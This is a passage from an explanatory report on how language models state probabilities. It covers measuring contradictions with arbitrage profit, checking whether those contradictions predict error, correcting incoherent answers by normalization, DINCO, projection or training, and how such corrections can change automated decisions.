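The most promising use of the format is to judge how reliable a model's answer is from the spread of its estimates. Jhang split 50 factual questions without anchors into two halves according to how far apart a model's estimates were. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was typically off by 3% in the half with the smaller spread and by a factor of 1.7 in the other half. The difference was similar for GPT-6.1 Sol. Qwen3-8B was typically off by a factor of 2 or more in both halves, so a small spread is no reason to trust its answer.

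In some models, the spread also changed sensibly with the evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the spread of estimates from Claude, GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and both Gemini configurations shrank by 10% to 18% when the prompt added a new fact. It was slightly wider when "Someone said that" introduced the same fact. Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern. Jhang looked for these patterns after seeing the main results, so users should check that the spread predicts errors on their own questions before relying on it.

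For a calculation, letting the model work through the arithmetic and give one answer is better than asking for five estimates. Five estimates are also a poor choice when an event may be almost certain or almost impossible, because any spread among them pulls the average away from the right answer. The format can be worth trying when the evidence is uncertain and a model keeps answering 0% or 100%. It needs to be checked against direct answers on questions where the effect of some new evidence is obvious, especially with small models.

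Neither study scored its probabilities against actual outcomes. Asking for five estimates may improve calibration by making forecasts less extreme, but it would reduce accuracy if the model's confidence was justified. Researchers can only tell which of these applies by using questions with known outcomes.

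## Scoring a whole set of answers for contradictions

Each test described so far checks for one kind of contradiction, such as probabilities that add up to more than one or a probability that changes when options are merged. Someone with a dozen related answers may prefer a single number for how badly they conflict. One such number, based on de Finetti's argument from bets, is the arbitrage profit, which is the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are coherent.

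### Turning probabilities into bets

As before, each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, but the bettor may now sell tickets as well as buy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the $1 the stake and the stated probability the betting quotient. If someone's betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients, called a Dutch book, guarantees one side a loss.

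By de Finetti's theorem, in the form given in *Revealed Rationality*, no Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities if and only if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. If the guaranteed profit against a set of answers is zero, then no other test of coherence could find a contradiction among those answers.

A study of stock-return forecasts from September 2026 contains a simple case. A model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges for a stock's next daily return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two numbers add up to only 0.7833. The profit follows in four steps:

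1. List the events: the first range, the second range, and either of the two.
2. Find the finest outcomes that these events distinguish. Here there are three, because the return can land in the first range, in the second or elsewhere.
3. Work out what each bet gains in each outcome. A ticket bought at price p gains 1 − p if the event happens and loses p if it does not. Selling the ticket reverses the signs.
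4. Choose the bets that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible.

The bettor should buy the two narrow ranges, which are too cheap, and sell the combined range.

| Where the return lands | Buy first range at 0.4000 | Buy second range at 0.3833 | Sell both combined at 0.8167 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First range | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
| Second range | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
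| Elsewhere | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | 0.0334 |

The bettor has staked $1 on each of three tickets, so the profit per unit staked is 0.0334 / 3 = 0.0111.

With more events, the best bets are harder to spot, and a linear program finds them. Let bᵢ be the amount staked on event i, with a minus sign for a sale, let pᵢ be its stated probability, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The program finds the largest t for which

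b₁(x₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(xₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every outcome j,

while |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| is at most 1. That largest t is the arbitrage profit. It is never negative, since the bettor can always decline to bet.

The program can find a larger contradiction than adding up the probabilities does. In an earlier example, a model gave three causes of a late flight probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30, and gave their negations 0.51, 0.66 and 0.69. Selling a ticket on each cause guarantees a profit of 0.15 / 3 = 0.050 per ticket. But buying "not something else" at 0.69 is equivalent to selling the third cause, "something else", at 0.31 instead of 0.30. This swap raises the profit to 0.16 / 3 = 0.053 per ticket.

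### Reading the number

The profit is also the smallest amount for which changing each probability by no more than that amount can make the set coherent. This follows from the mathematics of linear programs. In the stock example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering that of the combined range by the same amount makes the set coherent.

This makes it easy to allow for rounding. Rounding a coherent forecaster's answers to whole percentages can't produce a profit above 0.005, and rounding them to the nearest five points can't produce one above 0.025. Profits up to those limits may come from rounding alone.

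Adding questions to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor is free to ignore the new tickets. Profits are therefore comparable only between models that answered the same questions. The number of outcomes can also become unmanageable. Twenty logically independent events produce 2²⁰ outcomes, more than a million, so it is better to start with a small partition and build the events from it.

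### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

The stock-return study did this with four ranges. For each of 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date), the prompt listed the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation to put all stocks on the same scale. The lowest range covered returns below −1 and the highest covered returns of at least 1. Four ranges make 14 events (four single ranges, six pairs and four triples), leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. In the basic version, each question asked for the probability of one event to four decimal places.

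The researchers made 365,100 elicitations from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of these, 345,500 came from gpt-oss-120b, which they used for their experiments with different prompts.

The models' mean profits, which measure how much their answers contradict each other, ranged from 0.002 to 0.199. An event and its negation would yield a profit of 0.199 if their probabilities summed to about 1.40. The least coherent model's mean profit was about a hundred times that of the most coherent one, but the models were similarly accurate, with Brier scores all between 0.197 and 0.216.

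The subject explains much of this, because daily returns are so hard to predict that even a very good forecaster can do little more than state how often each range usually occurs. The models therefore had little room to differ in accuracy, though their answers could still contradict one another a great deal. If returns followed a normal curve, with the ranges divided at −1, 0 and 1, a very good forecaster would have an average Brier score of about 0.205 over the 14 events.

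Contradictions were larger when the events had more logical connections. In one experiment, the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b about four ranges for one stock and four joint events, each combining a range for that stock with a range for another. In half of the sets, the joint events together made up one of the single ranges, so their probabilities should have added up to that range's probability. In the other half, the joint events fell in different ranges. Both kinds of set had eight events, but the connected sets yielded 0.00097 more profit on average. When the joint events linked two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021. Both differences are small, but their 95% intervals exclude zero.

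The method doesn't require known outcomes, so the researchers could also apply it to forecasts for single trading days far in the future. The mean profit was 0.0080 for forecasts two years ahead, 0.0070 for five years and 0.0077 for ten.

### One event, a pair or all fourteen

The researchers then changed the query but kept the same next-day events. The table compares each version with the basic one, which gave gpt-oss-120b one event per query.

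| Change to the query | Effect on the mean profit |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement together | Lower |
| Two events together, neither containing the other and not complements | Higher |
| All 14 events together | Nearly zero, about what rounding would leave |
| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Adding how often each range occurred in the past 60 days | Lower |
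| Adding a procedure for forecasting from those frequencies | Much higher |
| Adding the company's name | Slightly higher |
| Adding the name and a news headline | Much higher |
| Adding an irrelevant personal note | Higher for most of the seven notes |

The result for all 14 events suggests that the model can add probabilities but doesn't produce the same four basic numbers in each separate call. It also fits the election study, in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent when its recent answers were in view. However, the researchers tested these changes on only one model and one set of questions. Most users also ask for one forecast at a time, without listing the 13 other events that would keep it consistent.

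Asking all the questions in a single query may have a drawback. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) compared separate and joint questions on a related task, in which models saw a few points on an unknown curve and estimated its height at other places. In tests on six models, estimates written in one reply were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the given points, perhaps because a poor early estimate distorted the later ones. This evidence is only indirect, because the models estimated quantities rather than stating probabilities.

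Lei and Cooper also used the estimates to guide searches for good solutions, such as a suitable thickness and porosity for a battery electrode. Asking the questions separately led to better choices than asking them together. Anyone who asks for 14 probabilities at once should therefore check that the answers are accurate as well as consistent.

Averaging repeated answers helped less than one might hope, because 95% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were identical in all five passes, which left little noise to remove. Averaging never makes matters worse, though, since the profit from averaged probabilities can't exceed the average of the separate profits.

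The irrelevant notes came from the person requesting the forecast. The two that raised the profit most were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting, and a remark about feeling really optimistic. Notes about morning coffee, a phone battery at 70%, fear of what the stock might do and savings invested in the company also raised it. The largest increase was about tenfold.

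An anchor that pulls all the answers the same way must produce contradictions, because the probabilities of an event and its negation can't both rise. Suppose the gut feeling of 70% gets a weight of 0.2 in every answer. If the probabilities of the four ranges summed to 1 before, they now sum to 0.8 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.70 = 1.36, which guarantees a profit of at least 0.36 / 4 = 0.09. This doesn't explain the effect of the notes without numbers, which perhaps lead the model to approach each question a little differently.

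### Do contradictions predict error?

Some connection between contradiction and error is guaranteed. In the worked example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 makes them coherent and improves their average Brier score by 0.0111², or about 0.0001, whatever the return turns out to be. That improvement is very small compared with an overall score of about 0.2, so contradictions are a useful warning only if they also tend to occur where a model is wrong for other reasons.

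In the stock-return study, the models that contradicted themselves more were nearly always less accurate. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the mean profit and the Brier score was 0.91. This is strong evidence about the order of the models on one task, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences, which were tiny for accuracy. The models are also not fully independent, since five are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.6. The correlation may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

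A ranking of models also doesn't tell a user which answers from one model to doubt. Potash's study of seven frontier models (October 2026) can help here, because each question had an exact answer to compare with. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful works out at 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability of closure is

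0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The table shows, in log-odds, how far each model's direct answers are from the ones calculated in this way from its other answers, and how large the error of the direct answers is. An error of 0.25 would move a probability of 50% to 56%, and an error of 1.68 would move it to 84%.

| Model | Average gap | Error when the gap was at most 0.1 | Error when the gap exceeded 0.5 | Cases with a gap above 0.5, of 130 | Reasoning tokens per answer |
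|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 1,100 |

Answers with a large gap between them had two to five times the error of consistent ones, partly because if two answers to the same question are 0.5 apart, at least one must be 0.25 or more from the truth. But two answers can also agree and share the same mistake, and every model still had an error of at least 0.21 when its answers agreed.

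More reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most consistent models used the fewest tokens, and when Potash compared wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less consistent.

The average gap also doesn't show whether asking again would help. Gemini and GLM both had an average gap of 0.26, but the part that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM. The persistent figure can exceed the average because it gives large gaps more weight. Taking several samples would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's. A fixed correction would help neither model much, because most of the persistent gaps pointed in different directions on different questions.

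Sometimes the contradiction shows which answer is wrong. One question gave records of 300 batteries and asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the rate among batteries that had in fact been charged slowly. Most of those came from an older production line, where slow charging worked better. DeepSeek's answers about each production line were all correct, and combining them gives the right figure, 0.605. Over all the questions about hidden causes, though, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

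### Earlier evidence from real forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) examined whether contradictions between a model's forecasts can be used to judge them before the outcomes are known. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and others on questions about events in mid-2024. These models are now outdated, but few other studies compare so many kinds of contradiction with the accuracy of real forecasts.

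Their measure is also a guaranteed profit, but the prices follow a different rule. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns ln q − ln p if it happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability n, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Under the logarithmic measure, two probabilities that should sum to one but are 0.50 and 0.60 score about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although their sum is also off by 0.10. The linear measure gives 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic measure is better when the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%, as it does for rare disasters.

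The researchers ran ten kinds of check. The basic conditional check requires that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equal the probability of both A and B. The table shows the correlation between the size of forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores. Each forecaster is a model with or without step-by-step reasoning. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to be less accurate.

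| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while negation, the simplest check, predicted it on only one. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the models' scores on a general knowledge test did, so overall ability may explain much of the correlation. There were also few forecasters, and with the 12 in the second column, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

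Paleka and colleagues then tested whether removing contradictions improves forecasts. They had GPT-4o-mini answer a question and a related one, such as its negation, and replaced the first answer with the probability that the most profitable trader would have set. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Contradictions can therefore be a sign of poor forecasting without being its main cause.

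### Perfectly coherent and useless

A forecaster of stock returns can be coherent and badly wrong, like the desert forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.5. The figures below are for three imaginary forecasters who ignore the data.

| Forecaster | Arbitrage profit | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every event 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives each of the four ranges 25% and adds them up | 0 | 0.214 |
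| Is always certain of the same range, and is right a third of the time | 0 | 0.38 |

The first forecaster would pass a test that used only events and their negations. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies three of their ten checks, and they expect a wide range of checks to be much harder to satisfy without real knowledge. The stock events expose this forecaster, since its 50% answers for the four ranges add up to 200%. More checks on the same events would never expose the other two forecasters, because their answers are coherent.

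If the published Brier scores are averages over the same 14 events, the second forecaster's 0.214 is slightly better than the 0.216 of the least accurate model, which had seen 60 days of returns. The same danger arises in training a model to avoid contradictions, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) includes an accuracy score in its training objective alongside the profit of an opposing trader.

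A user who compares models by their arbitrage profit should therefore also compute their Brier scores on similar questions that have already been resolved, and compare those scores with that of the even split. If a model doesn't score better than the even split, its coherence is no reason to use its forecasts.

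## Correcting probabilities that do not fit together

Users can correct contradictory probabilities with the least effort by doing arithmetic on the answers they already have. Other methods require extra questions, and retraining the model takes the most effort.

### Dividing by the sum

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30 to three causes of the late flight. Dividing each by their total, 1.15, gives 0.435, 0.304 and 0.261, which add up to one. Wang, Ma and Liu found that this kind of normalizing helped on some datasets and hurt on others. It corrects the probabilities only if every number is too high by the same factor and no option is missing.

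A model that shifts its answers towards one half breaks the first assumption. The next table uses the formula that fits some of Jev's averages, in which each answer is 0.14 plus 0.72 times the probability from the evidence.

| Cause | From the evidence | Stated | After dividing by 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.80 | 0.716 | 0.628 |
| Late incoming aircraft | 0.15 | 0.248 | 0.218 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.154 |

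The stated probability of weather was already too low, and dividing lowered it further. A user who knew the formula could recover the first column exactly by subtracting 0.14 from each answer and dividing the result by 0.72.

Rescaling probabilities so that they sum to 1 causes a different error when an option is missing. Suppose the user asks only about weather and a late incoming aircraft as causes of a flight delay, and the model gives 0.40 and 0.20. Both numbers may be right, with the remaining 0.40 belonging to causes the user didn't ask about. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.60, raises them to 0.67 and 0.33, which leaves no probability for those other causes.

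Dividing by the sum often changes little with current frontier models. Potash asked seven of them about each state of a hidden cause in a separate call, and the typical total was within 0.02 of one for every model. Dividing by the sum removed at most about a quarter of the average gap between a model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers. A fixed correction would not close the gap either, because most of the gap that persists across wordings differs from question to question.

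### DINCO, step by step

An open-ended question has no list of options to add up. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model invent the list. Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), works as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It produces alternative answers. If token probabilities are available, a search program follows the most probable ways of wording an answer. Otherwise the user asks the model for a list of candidates.
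3. In a separate call for each answer, the user asks whether that answer is correct. The confidence is either the token probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to one, or a written percentage.
4. A small second model compares the answers. It gives an alternative a low overlap weight if other alternatives already imply it, and a low contradiction weight if it is compatible with the original answer.
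5. The user multiplies each alternative's confidence by its two weights and adds the results to the original confidence. If the total is below one, the user replaces it with one.
6. The user divides the original confidence by the total.

If c₀ is the original confidence, and cᵢ, uᵢ and kᵢ are the confidence, overlap weight and contradiction weight of alternative i, then

corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + c₁u₁k₁ + c₂u₂k₂ + …).

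Here is a case with invented numbers. A user asks when an obscure botanist was born, and the model answers 1931.

| Answer | Confidence | Overlap weight | Contradiction weight | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (original) | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 |
| 1934 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1940 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1928 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| In the year 1928 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
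| Around 1931 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two entries for 1928 count as one, and "around 1931" doesn't count because it doesn't contradict 1931. The total is 2.50, so the confidence in 1931 falls from 0.80 to 0.80 / 2.50 = 0.32.

DINCO then averages this number with the model's self-consistency, which is the share of its repeated answers that agree. If the model answers five more times and gives 1931 twice, three of its six answers are 1931, so its self-consistency is 0.50. The final confidence is (0.32 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.41.

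The floor of one matters when the alternatives get so little probability that the total is below one. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 and all the alternatives together 0.10. Dividing by the total of 0.70 would raise the confidence to 0.86, although the list may have missed the year that the model would rate most probable. With the floor, the divisor is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.60.

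DINCO has to ask about each answer separately, because the contradictions it uses may not appear when a model rates all the candidates in one reply.

Those contradictions can be extreme. GPT-4.1 answered "two" when asked how many years a certain official had served, but the correct answer was three. It then rated its confidence in every whole number from 1 to 10 in separate calls, giving 100% to eight of them and 80% to the other two. DINCO's division reduced the model's confidence in "two" from 100% to 10%.

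The correction depends heavily on the overlap and contradiction weights. For Qwen3-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.240 with no correction, 0.171 when dividing with the weights, and 0.358 when dividing without them.

### Suggestibility and other explanations

Wang and Stengel-Eskin based the method on a preliminary study. They had Qwen3-8B separately rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so the total for a question could be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the model gave every candidate low confidence when it did not know the answer, the total would be about one on questions it answered correctly and about zero on the others. If it instead gave a wrong answer high confidence, the totals would be similar for both groups of questions.

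The mean and median totals were higher for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right, although some of the questions it got wrong had totals near zero. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models, and so did models writing biographies.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility. A model with little information about a subject gives a claim a higher probability because the claim appears in the prompt. If this inflates the probabilities of all the answers to a question by the same factor, dividing each probability by their total cancels that factor.

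The explanation is plausible because other evidence shows that prompts influence answers more when a model has less relevant knowledge. In Bose's anchoring experiment, the anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the model roughly repeated it when asked about invented quantities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's answers about capital cities rarely contradicted each other, but its answers about mountain heights and river lengths were so inconsistent that a bettor could typically guarantee a profit of 0.43 to 0.48 per unit staked.

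However, the same pattern could arise without suggestibility. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that totals above one also fit the Bayesian sampler, in which every judgment is pulled towards one half. Suppose ten exclusive answers cover every possibility, and each is judged from N imagined cases plus one extra case for it and one against. The ten probabilities then add up to (N + 10) / (N + 2), which is 1.8 for eight imagined cases and 3.0 for two. A model with less information would therefore have a higher total even if the claim's appearance in the prompt had no effect.

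The questions may also differ, since one with many similar possible answers, such as a question asking for a year, is easy to get wrong and has many believable alternatives. The students who judged other students' majors also gave higher totals when the evidence fitted every option. A chat model may also tend to say "yes" when it has no clear reason to say "no".

The cause matters because dividing is the right correction for a common factor but the wrong one for hedging, as the flight example showed. One could test for suggestibility by telling the model that a random-number generator picked the year it is rating. Its confidence should fall if it had treated the year's appearance as evidence, and stay the same if it was only hedging.

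### How much DINCO helps

The table shows the expected calibration error. For the biographies, the researchers split each text into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. DINCO used five alternatives and five repeated answers, while self-consistency alone used ten answers.

| Questions and model | Probability of "yes" | Self-consistency | "Yes" divided by the total | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
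| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.065 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
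| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 0.433 | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.076 |
| Biographies, Gemma-3-4B | 0.527 | 0.197 | 0.123 | 0.172 |

DINCO improved on the uncorrected confidence in every row. Dividing alone did so in all but one, where Qwen3-32B's error rose from 0.153 to 0.194, although its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.880. In that row, division made right and wrong answers a little easier to tell apart but moved the confidences further from the share of answers that were right.

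Half of DINCO's final number comes from self-consistency, so the division can't explain the whole gain. But repeated answers alone don't explain the gain either. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, 100 repeated answers were still less well calibrated than DINCO with its ten calls. DINCO needed 32% more computation than ten repeated answers.

On the short questions, the strongest competing method used the probability that the model assigned to the wording of its own answer. DINCO's calibration error was lower on average, by 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. But for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the competing method separated right from wrong answers about as well as DINCO, with an AUROC of 0.800 compared with DINCO's 0.786.

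Users who can't see token probabilities gain less. When the researchers used only written percentages and a list of candidates from the model, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.161 and its AUROC was only 0.605, below the 0.750 for self-consistency. Someone who wants to know which answers to check would do better to ask the question ten times and count how often the answers agree. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give more consistent probabilities.

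### Moving to the nearest coherent set

Dividing by a total makes sense only for a partition. For other sets of related answers, such as a statement and its paraphrase, a program can look for the coherent probabilities closest to the stated ones. Mathematicians call this projection. If distance is the sum of squared changes, projecting the three causes of the late flight subtracts 0.05 from each, giving 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. (If this would make a number negative, the program sets it to zero and takes the rest from the others.)

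The table compares both corrections by adding up the squared differences between the three probabilities and what happened. Lower is better.

| Actual cause | As stated | After subtracting 0.05 | After dividing by 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.50) | 0.4625 | 0.4550 | 0.4802 |
| Second (0.35) | 0.7625 | 0.7550 | 0.7410 |
| Third (0.30) | 0.8625 | 0.8550 | 0.8280 |

Projection improves the score by 0.0075 whatever the cause turns out to be. Dividing makes the score worse if the cause the model rated most likely is the correct one, because it lowers the largest probability the most.

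Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this guarantee holds for every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome, and no other set outscores a coherent one in every outcome. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each of these scoring rules has its own measure of distance, so the nearest coherent set depends on the rule.

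The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error of each answer, so a user who asked the extra questions only to improve one forecast may end up with a worse one. For example, if the first cause is the right one, its squared error rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, and the improvement comes from the other two.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* applied projection to a small Qwen model's answers to 412 factual propositions. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The fall amounts to at most about a dozen propositions and may be due to chance.

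Accuracy can fall without contradicting the theorem, because it depends only on which side of 50% each answer is on. If a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.40 in another, projection changes both to 0.475. The total squared error falls from 0.5625 to 0.5513, but the number of correct answers falls from one to zero because both probabilities are now below 50%.

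Older results show the opposite pattern. When Paleka and colleagues repaired the forecasts of GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.204 when they used negations and improved to 0.176 when they used paraphrases. Repairing a negation pair combines the original forecast with one minus the forecast for the negation. This cancels a lean towards "yes", but it also adds any error the model makes in handling the negated question. The balance of these two effects may have differed between the two models, so neither study shows which contradictions are generally worth repairing.

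Repairing one kind of contradiction can also make another worse. After four rounds of repair with negations, GPT-4o-mini's average violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004 on negations but rose from 0.006 to 0.035 on questions about two events both happening. Paleka and colleagues did not test a repair that uses all ten kinds of check, partly because one round would take 49 calls per question and each further round would multiply that number by 49.

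### Training against a bettor

A developer with access to a model's weights can train the model not to contradict itself, instead of correcting each set of answers. CORE does this for merged options. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* uses arbitrage profit for this training, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied to stock forecasts in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

The paper gives a reason why ordinary training on text might not be enough. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and 60% of those who assert it write in a formal style, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 after a formal question and 0.40 after an informal one. More text would not change this, because style carries information about the author, even though the style of a user's question has no bearing on whether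 the claim is true.

The training minimizes a sum of three terms:

loss = error on factual questions + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × (p − t)².

Here p is the model's probability for a statement, t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and λ and μ set the weight of each term. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the distance between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. For one statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English, the profit is half the difference between the two probabilities.

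A first version without the last term nearly eliminated the contradictions between statements and their negations. But in about half of the runs, the model either moved towards 50% for everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. On questions that required a chain of comparisons, average accuracy was 70%, compared with 95% for a model trained only on the facts.

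Adding the last term mostly solved this. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on new questions, averaged over ten training runs per method.

| Result | Trained on facts only | Trained on all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations (median) | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 94.0% | 91.4% |

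Without the profit term, the extra training on true and false statements lowered the bettor's profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats. The agreement between formats therefore came from the profit term. A second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, improved similarly, and most of its gain carried over to a wording of "not" that the training had not used.

The method is less reliable in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs with the same settings collapsed. Four further runs with different weights on the terms were stable, which is encouraging but too few to show that the new weights prevent collapse. All the questions came from templates, so it is unknown how well the training works on questions that people write freely.

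### Coherent because it is certain of everything

The same paper warns that a model can become coherent by giving probabilities near 0 or 1 without evidence for them. Suppose a model is asked which of two boxes an invented person put a ball in, and the prompt gives no clue. If it gives 0.99 to one box and 0.01 to the other, its answers are coherent because they add up to 1, but it should give each box 0.50.

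The paper measures how far answers are from 50%, on a scale where 50% scores 0, 90% about 0.53, 99% about 0.92 and complete certainty 1. Before any of the training, Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, and its typical arbitrage profit within one format was only 0.0001. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 0.3 and 0.7, with a profit of 0.024. So at least part of the larger model's apparent advantage in coherence came from unjustified certainty.

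However, SmolLM3-3B, a model from another developer, was much more certain about real things than about invented ones. A tester can make the same comparison by including questions about invented people and places. If a model also states probabilities near 0 or 100% for those questions, its low arbitrage profit is not evidence of good judgment.

### What a correction leaves in place

Making a set of probabilities fit together does not necessarily make them calibrated. If a model gives a wrong answer 0.90 and the only other answer 0.10, the total is already one, so neither dividing by the total nor projecting changes either number. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* likewise notes that its own training does not stop a model from being wrong about facts.

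Normalized probabilities also still depend on the chosen partition. GPT-4.1's corrected confidence of 0.10 in "two years" was an even split over the ten numbers on the list. If the model accepted every number listed, five candidates would have produced 0.20 and twenty would have produced 0.05, even though the model was the same.

The same is true when a model gives a whole distribution. In the example at the start, the model gave weather 0.57 on a list of two causes and 0.48 on a list of five, while the evidence supported 0.60. Each list already adds up to one, so dividing by the total changes neither. Projecting the two lists together would make them agree at about 0.54, which is further from 0.60 than the first answer. Both answers are too low, so a compromise between them is also too low. To remove the error, the user has to estimate the weight on the even split and correct for it, as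 in the regrouping test.

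## Deciding whether to act on a stated probability

Someone who only wants a rough idea of why a flight was late can ignore the difference between 0.57 and 0.48, but a program that acts on any probability above 0.50 would act on the first and not the second.

### One set of answers, two decisions

Suppose an airline's software rejects a claim for compensation when the probability that weather was the main cause of a delay exceeds 0.50. It asks a model about three causes separately and gets 0.55 for weather, 0.35 for a late incoming aircraft and 0.24 for something else. The software rejects the claim. If the programmer had first divided the answers by their sum, 1.14, weather would have had 0.48 and the airline would have paid. Other corrections lead back to a rejection:

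| Treatment of the answers | Weather | Late aircraft | Something else | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.240 | Reject |
| Dividing by the sum | 0.482 | 0.307 | 0.211 | Pay |
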